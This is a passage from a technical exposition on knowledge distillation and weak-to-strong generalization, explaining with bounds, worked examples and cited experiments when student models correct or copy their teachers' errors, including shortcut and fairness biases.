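Hara and Suzuki tried two corrections to the distance, but neither brought success back to its original level. Bad weighting was an obvious explanation to test, since the information had clearly improved. One correction rescaled the features so that the most variable ones didn't dominate the distance, and the other gave more weight to the directions that encode the hand's position.

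The drop is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test episodes, because both models attempted the same 1,000. It could still be due to chance in training, since each model was trained only once. Five versions of LeWorldModel trained on the stacking task, all with supervision on both the hand and the cubes but with different weights and random seeds, showed gains from 1.35 to 11.35 points.

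## Why can a student make fewer errors than its teacher?

The students in the SALT experiments had better features than their teachers, but the probes used to show this were trained on true labels. A student trained on pseudo-labels doesn't have true labels to learn from, and its loss penalizes every correction of the teacher. It can still make fewer errors than the teacher if it fails to copy the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

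### Where the disagreements fall

Let $y$ be the true label of an input, $t$ the teacher's label and $s$ the student's. Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

$$\Pr(s \neq y) \;\le\; \Pr(t \neq y) + \Pr(s \neq t)$$

This bound holds for every student, but it can't show that a student improves on its teacher, because the right-hand side is never smaller than the teacher's error. The exact relation is

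$$\Pr(s \neq y) = \Pr(t \neq y) - k + n$$

where $k$ is the share of inputs on which the student corrects the teacher, and $n$ is the share on which it gets wrong what the teacher got right. A perfect imitator never disagrees with the teacher, so $k$ and $n$ are both zero and it makes exactly the teacher's errors. Any other student beats its teacher only if $k$ is larger than $n$.

Suppose the data have two classes and form ten large clusters of equal size, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same true label. The student can tell the clusters apart but not the inputs within them, so it gives each cluster the label the teacher used most often there.

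| Teacher's mistakes | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each cluster, at random | 20% | 0% |
| All of two clusters | 20% | 20% |
| 60% of two clusters | 12% | 20% |
| 40% of each cluster, at random | 40% | 0% |

In the first row, correct labels outnumber wrong ones in every cluster. In the second, the two mislabelled clusters contain no correct labels, so more data from the same teacher wouldn't help. The third row shows that a student can even amplify its teacher's errors, and the fourth that a much worse teacher can produce a perfect student. The majority label is reliable only when there are enough examples. With 20% random errors, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time with five labels per cluster, and about 0.04% of the time with 25.

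A frozen teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are "random" only in the sense that they follow no pattern the student can learn. If this student could distinguish individual inputs, it could also learn the mistakes in the first row.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace the clusters with neighbourhoods, such as all the paraphrases of a text. Suppose that the student gives neighbours the same label. If a wrongly labelled text has a correctly labelled neighbour, the student can't reproduce the teacher's mistake on the one without making a new mistake on the other. A number $c$ measures how common such links are. If the student is right on a share $u$ of the correctly labelled texts, then at least a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled ones must have a neighbour among them. For a teacher with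 error $\varepsilon$ and a student that disagrees with it on a share $d$ of the texts, the bound then becomes, under some further conditions,

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; d + \varepsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

When $c$ is above two thirds, the second term is negative, so the student's error can be well below the teacher's.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a deliberately crude teacher. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by ignoring every other word. They instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a network that represents the meaning of a text, and this student couldn't fit the rule exactly. The table covers only the reviews the teacher labelled, and the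 student's figures are the worst of five runs.

| True class | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Measured $c$ | Simple bound | Refined bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 23% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 62% | 37% | 35% |

The same student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones. With two classes, the error rates and the disagreement rate determine $k$ and $n$. If the worst figures came from the same run, the student corrected the teacher on about 13.5% of the positive reviews and made new mistakes on about 15.5%. It disagreed with the teacher far more often on positive reviews than on negative ones, but about half of its disagreements on positive reviews were new mistakes.

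### Errors the student can't represent

For squared error, we can calculate exactly how much of the teacher's error the student inherits and how much it corrects. Let the teacher's function be $t = f + e$, where $f$ is the true function and $e$ is the teacher's error. Let $\lVert h \rVert^2$ be the average of $h(x)^2$ over the data, and call two functions perpendicular if their product averages to zero. Suppose the student can represent every function in a set $V$ that is closed under addition and scaling, such as all linear probes on a fixed set of features.

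Each function then splits into a part inside $V$ and a part perpendicular to everything in $V$:

$$f = f_V + f_\perp, \qquad e = e_V + e_\perp$$

With unlimited data, the student learns the function in $V$ that is closest to the teacher. This is the teacher's projection onto $V$, $s = f_V + e_V$. Subtracting the truth leaves $s - f = e_V - f_\perp$, and because these two pieces are perpendicular,

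$$\lVert s - f \rVert^2 = \lVert e_V \rVert^2 + \lVert f_\perp \rVert^2$$

The student inherits $e_V$, the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, and filters out the rest, $e_\perp$. But its error also includes $f_\perp$, the part of the truth that it can't represent. The teacher's error is $\lVert e_V \rVert^2 + \lVert e_\perp \rVert^2$, so the student does better exactly when $\lVert f_\perp \rVert^2$ is smaller than $\lVert e_\perp \rVert^2$.

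Suppose the teacher's error has a component of 3 in one direction and 4 in a perpendicular direction, for a total squared error of $9 + 16 = 25$. Suppose also that the student can represent the whole truth. If it can represent only the first direction of the teacher's error, its squared error is 9. If it can represent only the second, its squared error is 16, and if it can represent both, it inherits all 25. If the student with a squared error of 9 could not represent a part of the truth whose squared size is 20, its squared error would rise to 29, which is more than the teacher's.

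The same formula shows why random errors are easier to remove. If the student can represent only 100 of 1,000 perpendicular directions, projection removes 90% of the squared size of an error spread evenly over all 1,000, but none of a systematic error that lies within those 100. In the earlier example with gardens and sofas, the conditional mean is also a projection, onto the functions of the visible part of the picture, so the student inherited the systematic error but not the random one.

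### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this geometry into a general result about students that outperform weaker teachers, which is what weak-to-strong generalization means. They call the squared distance between student and teacher after training the misfit, and proved that

$$\lVert s - f \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert t - f \rVert^2 - \lVert s - t \rVert^2$$

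The simple bound adds disagreement to the teacher's error, whereas this one subtracts it. In the example with components 3 and 4, the student that inherits only the 3 has a misfit of 16, so its error is $25 - 16 = 9$.

The result assumes that the loss is squared error, that the student finds the best possible fit to the teacher over the whole data distribution, and that the student can represent the true function. It also assumes that the set of functions available to the student is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The student could therefore move in a straight line towards the truth without leaving the set. Because the student is already the best fit, no step along that line can bring it closer to the teacher. The lines from the student to the truth and to the teacher must then meet at a right angle or a wider one, and the inequality follows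 from Pythagoras's theorem.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for finite data and for true functions that the student can only approximate. This version has extra error terms. The terms due to the limited sample shrink with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving them takes 16 times as many pseudo-labels.

In the team's experiments on 100 synthetic tasks, the student's gain was almost equal to its misfit. The two were less closely matched on real data. The team used eight different teachers to train a student to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student's error was always higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1, so the extra terms were not negligible.

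A large misfit doesn't by itself show that the student has improved on its teacher. When the team swapped the two models, so that the better one became the teacher, the misfit was close to the accuracy the student lost. The larger network wasn't always the better student. After pretraining on 5 tasks with 250 examples each instead of 10 tasks with 2,000, it had worse features than the smaller network, and its misfit again reflected lost accuracy. Interpreting a misfit requires knowing whether the student can represent the truth, which can't be determined from the pseudo-labels.

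Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) later extended the result, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, to a family of losses that covers classification with cross-entropy. Because neural classifiers usually don't form a convex set, they also analysed weighted averages of $k$ student models. This adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a truth that the student can represent. Their inequality applies to averages over many possible training runs, and has the form

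$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit} + \text{residual}$$

The residual is zero if the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced this student. Suppose every such teacher has the same bias $b$ plus an error that varies between training runs with variance $\sigma^2$. The teachers' average squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2$. A student that matches their average has error $b^2$ and misfit $\sigma^2$, so it removes the variable part and keeps the bias. In practice there is only one frozen teacher, and a result about averages doesn't guarantee that its student will improve on it.

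### The weak-to-strong experiments

The theory followed an experiment at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

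$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

It is 0 if the student is only as good as its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

One of the smaller experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the teacher. The students were linear probes on the frozen features of two self-supervised DINO models, forerunners of DINOv3. DINO's pretraining used no labels, and the probes learned only from AlexNet's predictions.

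| DINO model | AlexNet teacher | Probe on AlexNet's labels | Probe on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students were several points more accurate than their teacher, so good features helped even when all the labels came from a weaker model. The more accurate student has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

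The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, such as answering science questions and judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. On ChatGPT reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

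To make students copy fewer mistakes, the team added an auxiliary confidence loss. If $p$ is the teacher's predicted distribution, $q$ the student's, and $\hat q$ the student's own prediction rounded to a definite answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CE}(q, p) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(q, \hat q)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with the second distribution as the target. The weight $\beta$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

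For example, suppose the teacher gives an answer a 40% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. In ordinary training the target is 0.4, and the gradient is proportional to $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.75$, the combined target is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$. The gradient is then proportional to $0.9 - 0.85 = 0.05$, a tenth as large, so training pushes the student away from its own answer much less strongly.

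With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it reinforces whatever the student already predicts, right or wrong, and it slightly reduced the accuracy of smaller students, whose own predictions were presumably less reliable.

### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues worried that a strong student would learn to predict its teacher's answers instead of the true ones, and they found signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires true labels. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible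 only if they shared some mistakes.

The team then tested how much the type of error matters, using probes on a language model's features for a set of science questions. In one version, the teacher's probe used only some of the features and the student's used all of them, so the student could represent the teacher's function exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. In another, the team flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's, and a student trained on them became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, the team added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to the teacher's before the flips, so the student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the projection formula predicts.

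In an extreme test, the researchers added a sentence with the teacher's answer to every question, so the student could copy the teacher just by repeating it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

These results limit what the main experiments can show about human supervision. The large models in those experiments had not been trained to predict the mistakes of small ones. A future model trained on a lot of human text may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be too optimistic. The language tasks may also have been unusually easy because the pretraining data probably contained similar questions with good answers, a problem the DINO experiment avoids.

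### What stops a large student from copying?

The projection formula relies on a permanent limit on what the student can represent. A large network can fit almost any set of labels, so some other limit must prevent it from copying the teacher completely. Theorists have proposed several such limits, mostly for linear models or small networks.

Early stopping is one possible explanation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies images that contain an easy signal, a hard one or both, much as a picture of a dog might show its face, its tail or both. The linear teacher can use only the easy signal, so it does no better than guessing on images with only the hard one. On images with both, its labels are usually right, and a more flexible student can learn from them what the hard signal means. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error on new images while its predictions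 still differ from many of the teacher's labels. In experiments, training the student further, until it fitted all the teacher's labels, raised its error close to the teacher's.

A student can also fit every wrong label and still do well on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting. Oh and colleagues prove that this happens when data are scarcer, but not too scarce. The student memorizes the wrong labels through noise specific to each training image, which doesn't recur in new images. With too little data, the memorized noise does harm its predictions. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) explains the improvement the same way for linear models. A student that agrees perfectly with its teacher on the training set therefore won't necessarily copy the teacher's errors elsewhere.

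Other explanations depend on the student's features. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent. Such a student quickly learns the directions in which its features vary most but learns very little along the others, so it picks up little of the teacher's noise in those directions. The paper divides the student's error into parts due to mismatched features, noise inherited from the teacher, and the student's own training.

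A student can improve on its teacher by a large margin. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in networks whose first layer is random, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error to a tenth can reduce the student's to a hundredth. This holds for a particular kind of target function when training stops at a suitable time. In other cases the improvement is smaller or absent.

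Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that none of these advantages is necessary. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student is limited only by the number of pseudo-labels. If the models have 1,000 weights, 1,000 pseudo-labels on independent inputs make the student an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer pseudo-labels, training gives the student the smallest weights that fit, which are the projection of the teacher's weights onto the directions of the student's training inputs.

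A model with two weights and a student trained on one pseudo-label can illustrate this. If the true weights are (4, 0) and the teacher's are (4, 3), the teacher's squared distance from the truth is 9. A student whose one input lies along the first axis learns (4, 0), which is exactly right. If the input lies along the second axis, the student learns (0, 3), whose squared distance from the truth is 25. Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, so a small sample captures those directions first. Whether this helps the student depends on how much of the truth and how much of the teacher's noise lie in those directions. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate how many pseudo-labels the student can train on and still improve on the teacher. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, these numbers can form one range or two separate ones.

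This contradicts Moniri and Hassani (2025), who, according to Zeinalpour and Najafi, argued that a student with more weights than examples needs regularization, a penalty on large weights, because it otherwise loses information from the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi agree that the student loses information, but show that this can help if most of what it loses is noise.

The accounts also differ on whether more pseudo-labels help. In the cluster example, more labels make the vote more reliable, whereas in Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, too many labels turn the student into a copy of its teacher. Their second model, in which the student has more random features than the teacher, explains the difference. Either the number of labels or the number of features can be the bottleneck that filters out the teacher's errors, and increasing the other only reduces noise. The cluster student can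 learn only ten labels, however much data it gets, so extra data can't make it copy errors within a cluster. A large language model has no such limit. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite language model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even though the student was much larger than its teacher.

The effect of the student's size is less settled. Xu and colleagues prove, for one type of regression, that a large enough student approaches the average of its possible teachers and so outperforms the teacher it learned from. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, PGR rose with the student's size on the language tasks, but on chess puzzles, larger students of the same teacher had lower PGR. A larger student can represent more of the truth but also more of the teacher's errors, and none of these theories predicts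 which effect will be stronger on a given task.

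## How many of the teacher's mistakes does a student copy?

A student can repeat its teacher's mistake without copying it, because networks trained separately on the same images tend to fail on the same hard ones. Counting copied mistakes therefore requires a control model to estimate how often the student would have made the same mistakes anyway. Mason-Williams and colleagues built their study around such controls. They trained 4,189 models on images, sounds and text, and concluded that distillation transfers a teacher's wrong answers more strongly than its right ones.

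### Two controls

In the main experiments, the student has the same architecture and the same initial weights as the teacher, so it could in principle become an exact copy. It learns from the usual mix of true labels and soft targets, at a temperature of 1 and with a teacher weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

One control is an independent model that also starts from the teacher's initial weights, but learns from the labels alone and receives the training examples in a different order. The other control keeps the student's loss but replaces the teacher's distribution with a uniform one, which gives each of $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Any benefit that remains can't come from information in the teacher's outputs.

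Let $A_{\text{right}}$ be the share of the teacher's right answers that a model repeats, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the share of its wrong answers. A model repeats a wrong answer only if it chooses the same wrong class. The study compares the student with a control:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control})$$

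If the student is closer to the teacher than the controls are and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{right}}$, Mason-Williams and colleagues call the result negative asymmetric transfer.

Here is an example with 100 inputs, of which the teacher gets 64 right and 36 wrong:

| | Repeats of the 64 right answers | Repeats of the 36 wrong answers | Total agreement | Model's own correct answers |
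|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59 (92.2%) | 21 (58.3%) | 80 | 64 |
| Student | 61 (95.3%) | 25 (69.4%) | 86 | 64 |
| Change | +3.1 points | +11.1 points | +6 | 0 |

The student copies four more of the teacher's mistakes than the control does, but both give 64 correct answers. The control corrects the teacher on five inputs and makes five new mistakes, while the student corrects it on three and makes three new mistakes.

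### Results on TinyImageNet

The totals in the example roughly match a real result on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Researchers first trained ordinary teachers, which correctly classified 99.98% of their training images and about 61% of the test images. Their students were hardly more similar to them than the independent models were, with only about 0.2% extra agreement on wrong answers.

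The team then trained new teachers and students on randomly distorted versions of the images. These teachers did better on the test set, at about 64%, but fitted only 84% of the training set. With $\alpha = 0.9$, extra agreement on wrong answers rose to about 12%. For one of the teachers, the student disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of test images and the independent model on 19.6%, although their accuracies were nearly the same (64.2% for the student and 64.0% for the independent model).

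The 12% is a share of the images the teacher got wrong, not of all images. Total agreement rose by only 6.0 points, so if the 12% applied to all images, agreement on right answers would have fallen, but it rose. The teacher was wrong on about 36% of the images, so the student copied roughly 4.3 more mistakes per 100 images. The Remaining 1.7 agreements per 100 images were on right answers, which is about 2.6% of the images the teacher got right. These figures are approximate, partly because the study measures the 12% against whichever control did best.

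Most of the extra copying did not lower accuracy. Because new mistakes offset corrections, a student that makes 1.7 fewer new mistakes per 100 images but gains only 0.2 points of accuracy must also make about 1.5 fewer corrections. The other 2.9 of the 4.3 extra copied mistakes replaced different wrong answers.

### Room for more agreement

One objection is that agreement on right answers has less room to rise, because the independent model learns from the same labels and already agrees with the teacher on most of them. The published averages are enough to test this. The independent model was almost exactly as accurate as the teacher, so it must have corrected the teacher about as often as it made new mistakes. Corrections and new mistakes together can't exceed the 19.6 disagreements per 100 images, so there were at most about 9.7 new mistakes. The independent model therefore repeated at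 least 85% of the teacher's right answers and at most 73% of its wrong ones. This left room for agreement to rise by at most 15 points on the right answers and at least 27 points on the wrong ones.

It is fairer to compare the shares of the remaining disagreement that distillation removed. In the 100-input example, it removed two of the five disagreements on the teacher's right answers (40%) and four of the 15 on its wrong ones (27%), which reverses the asymmetry. For the real result, the averages don't show which share was larger, because that depends on how many new mistakes the independent model made. If it made about 5.4 per 100 images, the two shares would be equal, at 31%. If it made fewer, distillation would have removed a larger share on right answers, and if it made more, a larger share on wrong ones.

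The objection therefore weakens the claim that distillation favours errors, but not the finding that students copy them. About 4.3 of the 6.0 extra agreements per 100 images were on wrong answers, and accuracy hardly improved. By a similar calculation, the student repeated between 62% and 81% of its teacher's mistakes in total, and the independent model repeated between 46% and 73%. Many of the shared mistakes would have occurred without distillation.

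### Why wrong answers add more to training

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the gradient of the loss. At a temperature of 1, the gradient with respect to the student's logit for class $c$ is

$$q_c - \big[(1-\alpha)\,y_c + \alpha\,p_c\big]$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The student is thus learning a mixture of the label and the teacher's output. For a wrong class, training on labels alone would push the student's probability towards zero, but the mixture pushes it towards $\alpha p_c$.

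Suppose the teacher assigns probability 0.6 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the true class. If the teacher's output has weight $\alpha = 0.9$ in the student's target and the label has weight 0.1, the target is 0.54 for the wrong class and 0.37 for the true class, so a student that fits it copies the teacher's mistake. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the values are 0.30 and 0.65, and the student predicts the true class. If the teacher instead assigns 0.95 to the true class, the target for that class at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 0.955, close to the label's value of 1. The teacher's term therefore changes training most where the teacher's prediction contradicts the label.

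This also explains why the ordinary TinyImageNet teachers had so little effect. They were wrong on only two in every 10,000 training images, so their outputs nearly duplicated the labels. The teachers trained on distorted images were wrong on 16% of the training set, which gave students many more mistakes to learn.

The formula doesn't predict the size of the asymmetry, and it applies only to students that match the teacher's output probabilities. However, training a student to match the teacher's features doesn't prevent it from copying wrong answers. When the team trained a small language model to match a middle layer of its teacher as well as the labels, agreement again rose more on wrong answers. The effect was stronger for the fifth of the model's six blocks than for the fourth.

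### Uniform targets, temperature and size

The uniform control also tests whether improvements in accuracy come from the teacher at all. Each row of the next table covers one teacher, and each of the last two columns shows the best result over the three values of $\alpha$.

| Dataset | Independent model | Student | Uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
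| TinyImageNet, distorted images | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| UrbanSound8K (city noises) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| TinyShakespeare (next letter) | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

Uniform targets beat the teacher's on four of the six datasets. They work like label smoothing, a standard way to discourage overconfident predictions, so some gains from distillation may come from softer targets rather than from anything the teacher learned. Uniform targets can also greatly reduce accuracy when they dominate the loss, as on TinyImageNet, where accuracy fell to 40.0% at $\alpha = 0.9$. On ImageNet, where the teacher was a much stronger network with about 81% accuracy, its targets were clearly better than uniform ones.

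Raising the temperature reduced copying but also the benefit of having a teacher. With a smaller student on TinyShakespeare, the largest extra agreement on wrong answers fell from 6.3% at a temperature of 1 to 3.8% at 2 and 2.2% at 4. Extra agreement on right answers fell from 1.9% to 0.9% and then to 0.1%. Some of these drops may be due to a weaker teacher term, because Mason-Williams and colleagues leave the usual factor $T^2$ out of their written loss, although they mention the factor elsewhere.

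Larger students copied the teacher more. When the team widened the TinyShakespeare student from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, its extra agreement with the teacher grew about 2.4 times on right answers and more than five times on wrong ones. The same ceiling affects this comparison.

### Planted errors

A planted error avoids the problem of shared difficulty, because an independent model has no reason to make it. In one experiment, the team trained a teacher on Shakespeare's text with every "the" changed to "tha". They then counted how often each model continued "th" with each letter on clean text:

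| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent model | 106 | 665 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 436 | 344 |
| Uniform targets, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 127 | 826 |

Even the independent model wrote "tha" 106 times, presumably because words such as "that" begin with it. The student copied almost all of the error at $\alpha = 0.9$, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ the labels suppressed it completely.

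How fast a student picks up a teacher's error also depends on the loss. Li, Jiang and colleagues (*ErrOPD*, 2026) fine-tuned language models to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, then used them to teach students that almost never made this error. The students wrote their own answers and were trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each step of those answers. With forward KL, the direction used in the soft-target loss, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. With reverse KL, which swaps teacher and student in the formula, it rose by less than 0.05 points.

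The difference comes from how strongly each loss pushes on a choice the student rarely makes. If the teacher makes the error with probability $p$ and the student with probability $q$, the student's log-odds of the error change at a rate proportional to

$$p - q \;\;\text{(forward)}, \qquad q(1-q)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right] \;\;\text{(reverse)}$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.0007$, the gradient is about 0.2 under forward KL and 0.004 under reverse KL, a difference of nearly 50 times. To test this explanation, the team gave reverse KL the larger gradient only at the point where the list could end early. The error then spread in both pairs of models tested.

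Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When training ran five times as long as the original 42 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students picked up the teacher's error. Qwen3 students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. The error was never the teacher's most likely output, so a test that compares only top answers, such as Mason-Williams and colleagues' test, could miss it.

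### Copied mistakes and removed mistakes

Students can copy many mistakes and still become much more accurate. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) studied classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at the Large Hadron Collider. The classifiers had to distinguish jets that come from top quarks from ordinary background jets. The researchers distilled six teachers into five small students, using soft targets with $\alpha = 0.7$ and a temperature of 2, and set every classifier's threshold so that it accepted half of the top-quark jets. They counted each background jet that a classifier accepted as a mistake.

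In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. Since the jet is the same and only the teacher changes, it is hard to attribute the shared mistakes to difficult jets.

Distillation removed far more mistakes than it added. A small transformer trained without a teacher wrongly accepted one background jet in 393, or about 509 of the roughly 200,000 in the test set. After distillation from the strongest teacher, it accepted one in 604 (about 331), close to the teacher's one in 644 (about 311). Compared with the transformer trained without a teacher, the distilled student made far fewer mistakes on jets the teacher classified correctly and somewhat more on jets the teacher got wrong.

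Teacher quality explains most of the difference from the TinyImageNet result. The TinyImageNet teacher was no more accurate than the independent model (63.9% against 64.0%), so a student had little to gain by copying it. The strongest jet classifier was much better than the students were on their own, and the average improvement in background rejection rose from 9% with the weakest teacher to 40% with the strongest. Mason-Williams and colleagues' ImageNet experiment fits this pattern, because its strong teacher improved the student's accuracy even though their agreement rose more on wrong answers than on right ones.

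Even a strong teacher can make a student worse on some inputs. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the top-quark jets by the probability the teacher gave to the correct class. In the lowest tenth, the teacher got about half of the jets wrong, and students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher. Distillation made students' predictions on these jets worse.

### Shortcuts and group bias

Average accuracy can also hide mistakes that fall mainly on one kind of input. A model can make such mistakes when it relies on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, if most photographs of seabirds show water, a classifier can do well by recognizing the water but fail on a seabird standing on land. Debiasing methods train a model to rely less on shortcuts.

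In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether the effect of debiasing survives distillation. They trained language and image models of several sizes, both normally and with eight debiasing methods, then distilled the larger models into smaller ones. They measured accuracy on ordinary test data and on data where the shortcut fails, and called the difference the spurious gap. For image datasets, the second score was accuracy on the worst-performing group.

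The students were less accurate than their larger teachers on both kinds of data. They usually followed the teacher on ordinary inputs but often diverged where the shortcut failed. A better teacher didn't reliably help. For the smallest student, switching to a larger teacher without debiasing widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Transfer worked best when teacher and student were similar in size.

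A smaller model might have been less robust anyway, so it is more informative to compare the student with a model of the same size, trained with the same debiasing but no teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary data, but on text examples where the shortcut failed, it changed accuracy by no more than about a point in either direction. The spurious gap grew mainly because ordinary accuracy rose and robustness did not. This is better evidence that students fail to acquire a teacher's robustness than that they copy its shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the teachers' remaining bias may also contribute, and they found cases where the student was right and the teacher wrong.

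*PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of inherited bias. Its teachers match pictures with text, and they choose some classes too often because of their training data and the wording of the class descriptions. The teachers' predictions also form clusters, leaving some combinations of class probabilities unused. If a student with weight $\lambda$ on the true labels fits its targets to within an error $\epsilon$, a teacher cluster of radius $r$ reappears in the student's predictions with a radius of at most $(1-\lambda)r + \epsilon$, shifted towards the true label. This follows almost directly from assuming a close fit, but it also agrees with the measurements, in which the distilled students' predictions were closer to the expected cluster centres than those of models trained without a teacher. Distillation still improved accuracy greatly, because the students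 had very few labels of their own.

Bias between groups of people obeys a similar rule. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the teacher's average predictions for two groups, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the student's. The proof in *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the triangle inequality:

$$|s_0 - s_1| \;\le\; |t_0 - t_1| + |s_0 - t_0| + |s_1 - t_1|$$

If the teacher's averages for two groups differ by 0.18 and the student stays within 0.02 of the teacher in each group, the student's gap must be between 0.14 and 0.22. Close imitation therefore prevents the student from widening an unfair gap much or closing it.

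The inequality covers only average predictions, and other measures of fairness can change more. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) compared a teacher and its student on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, using two measures of fairness. The first is the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The second, the equalized-odds gap, is the largest difference between groups in the rate of true or false positives.

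| Measure | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, by sex | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| Equalized odds, by sex | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Positive predictions, by race | 0.240 | 0.256 |
| Equalized odds, by race | 0.431 | 0.490 |

The gaps between the sexes shrank slightly, and those between racial groups grew. The rate of correct positives rose for every racial group, but by different amounts. The increase in the last row is weak evidence because the comparison included groups with as few as 20 people, where one changed prediction can move a rate by five percentage points or more. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) also warns that distillation can change social bias in ways that ordinary performance scores don't reveal.

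### Inherited visual artefacts

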